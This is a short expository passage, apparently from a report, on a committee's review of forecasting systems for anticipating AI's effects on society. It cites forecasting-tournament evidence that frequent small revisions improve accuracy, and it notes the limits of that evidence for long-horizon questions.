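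The committee had little evidence that this would work. It examined three existing systems and judged that they could help people anticipate new technologies, but one of them, X2, had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel on AI is closer to what the committee wanted, though most of its questions about society have no answers yet.

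Forecasting tournaments on world politics provide better evidence. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) found that people who revised their forecasts often and by small amounts were more accurate than those who made rare, large revisions. This may be partly because careful people both update often and forecast well, so a careless forecaster would not necessarily improve by updating more. Most of the questions also had answers within about a year, so the result supports monthly updates to forecasts of next year's hiring much more strongly than monthly updates to forecasts of what AI will do to families or governments by 2050.
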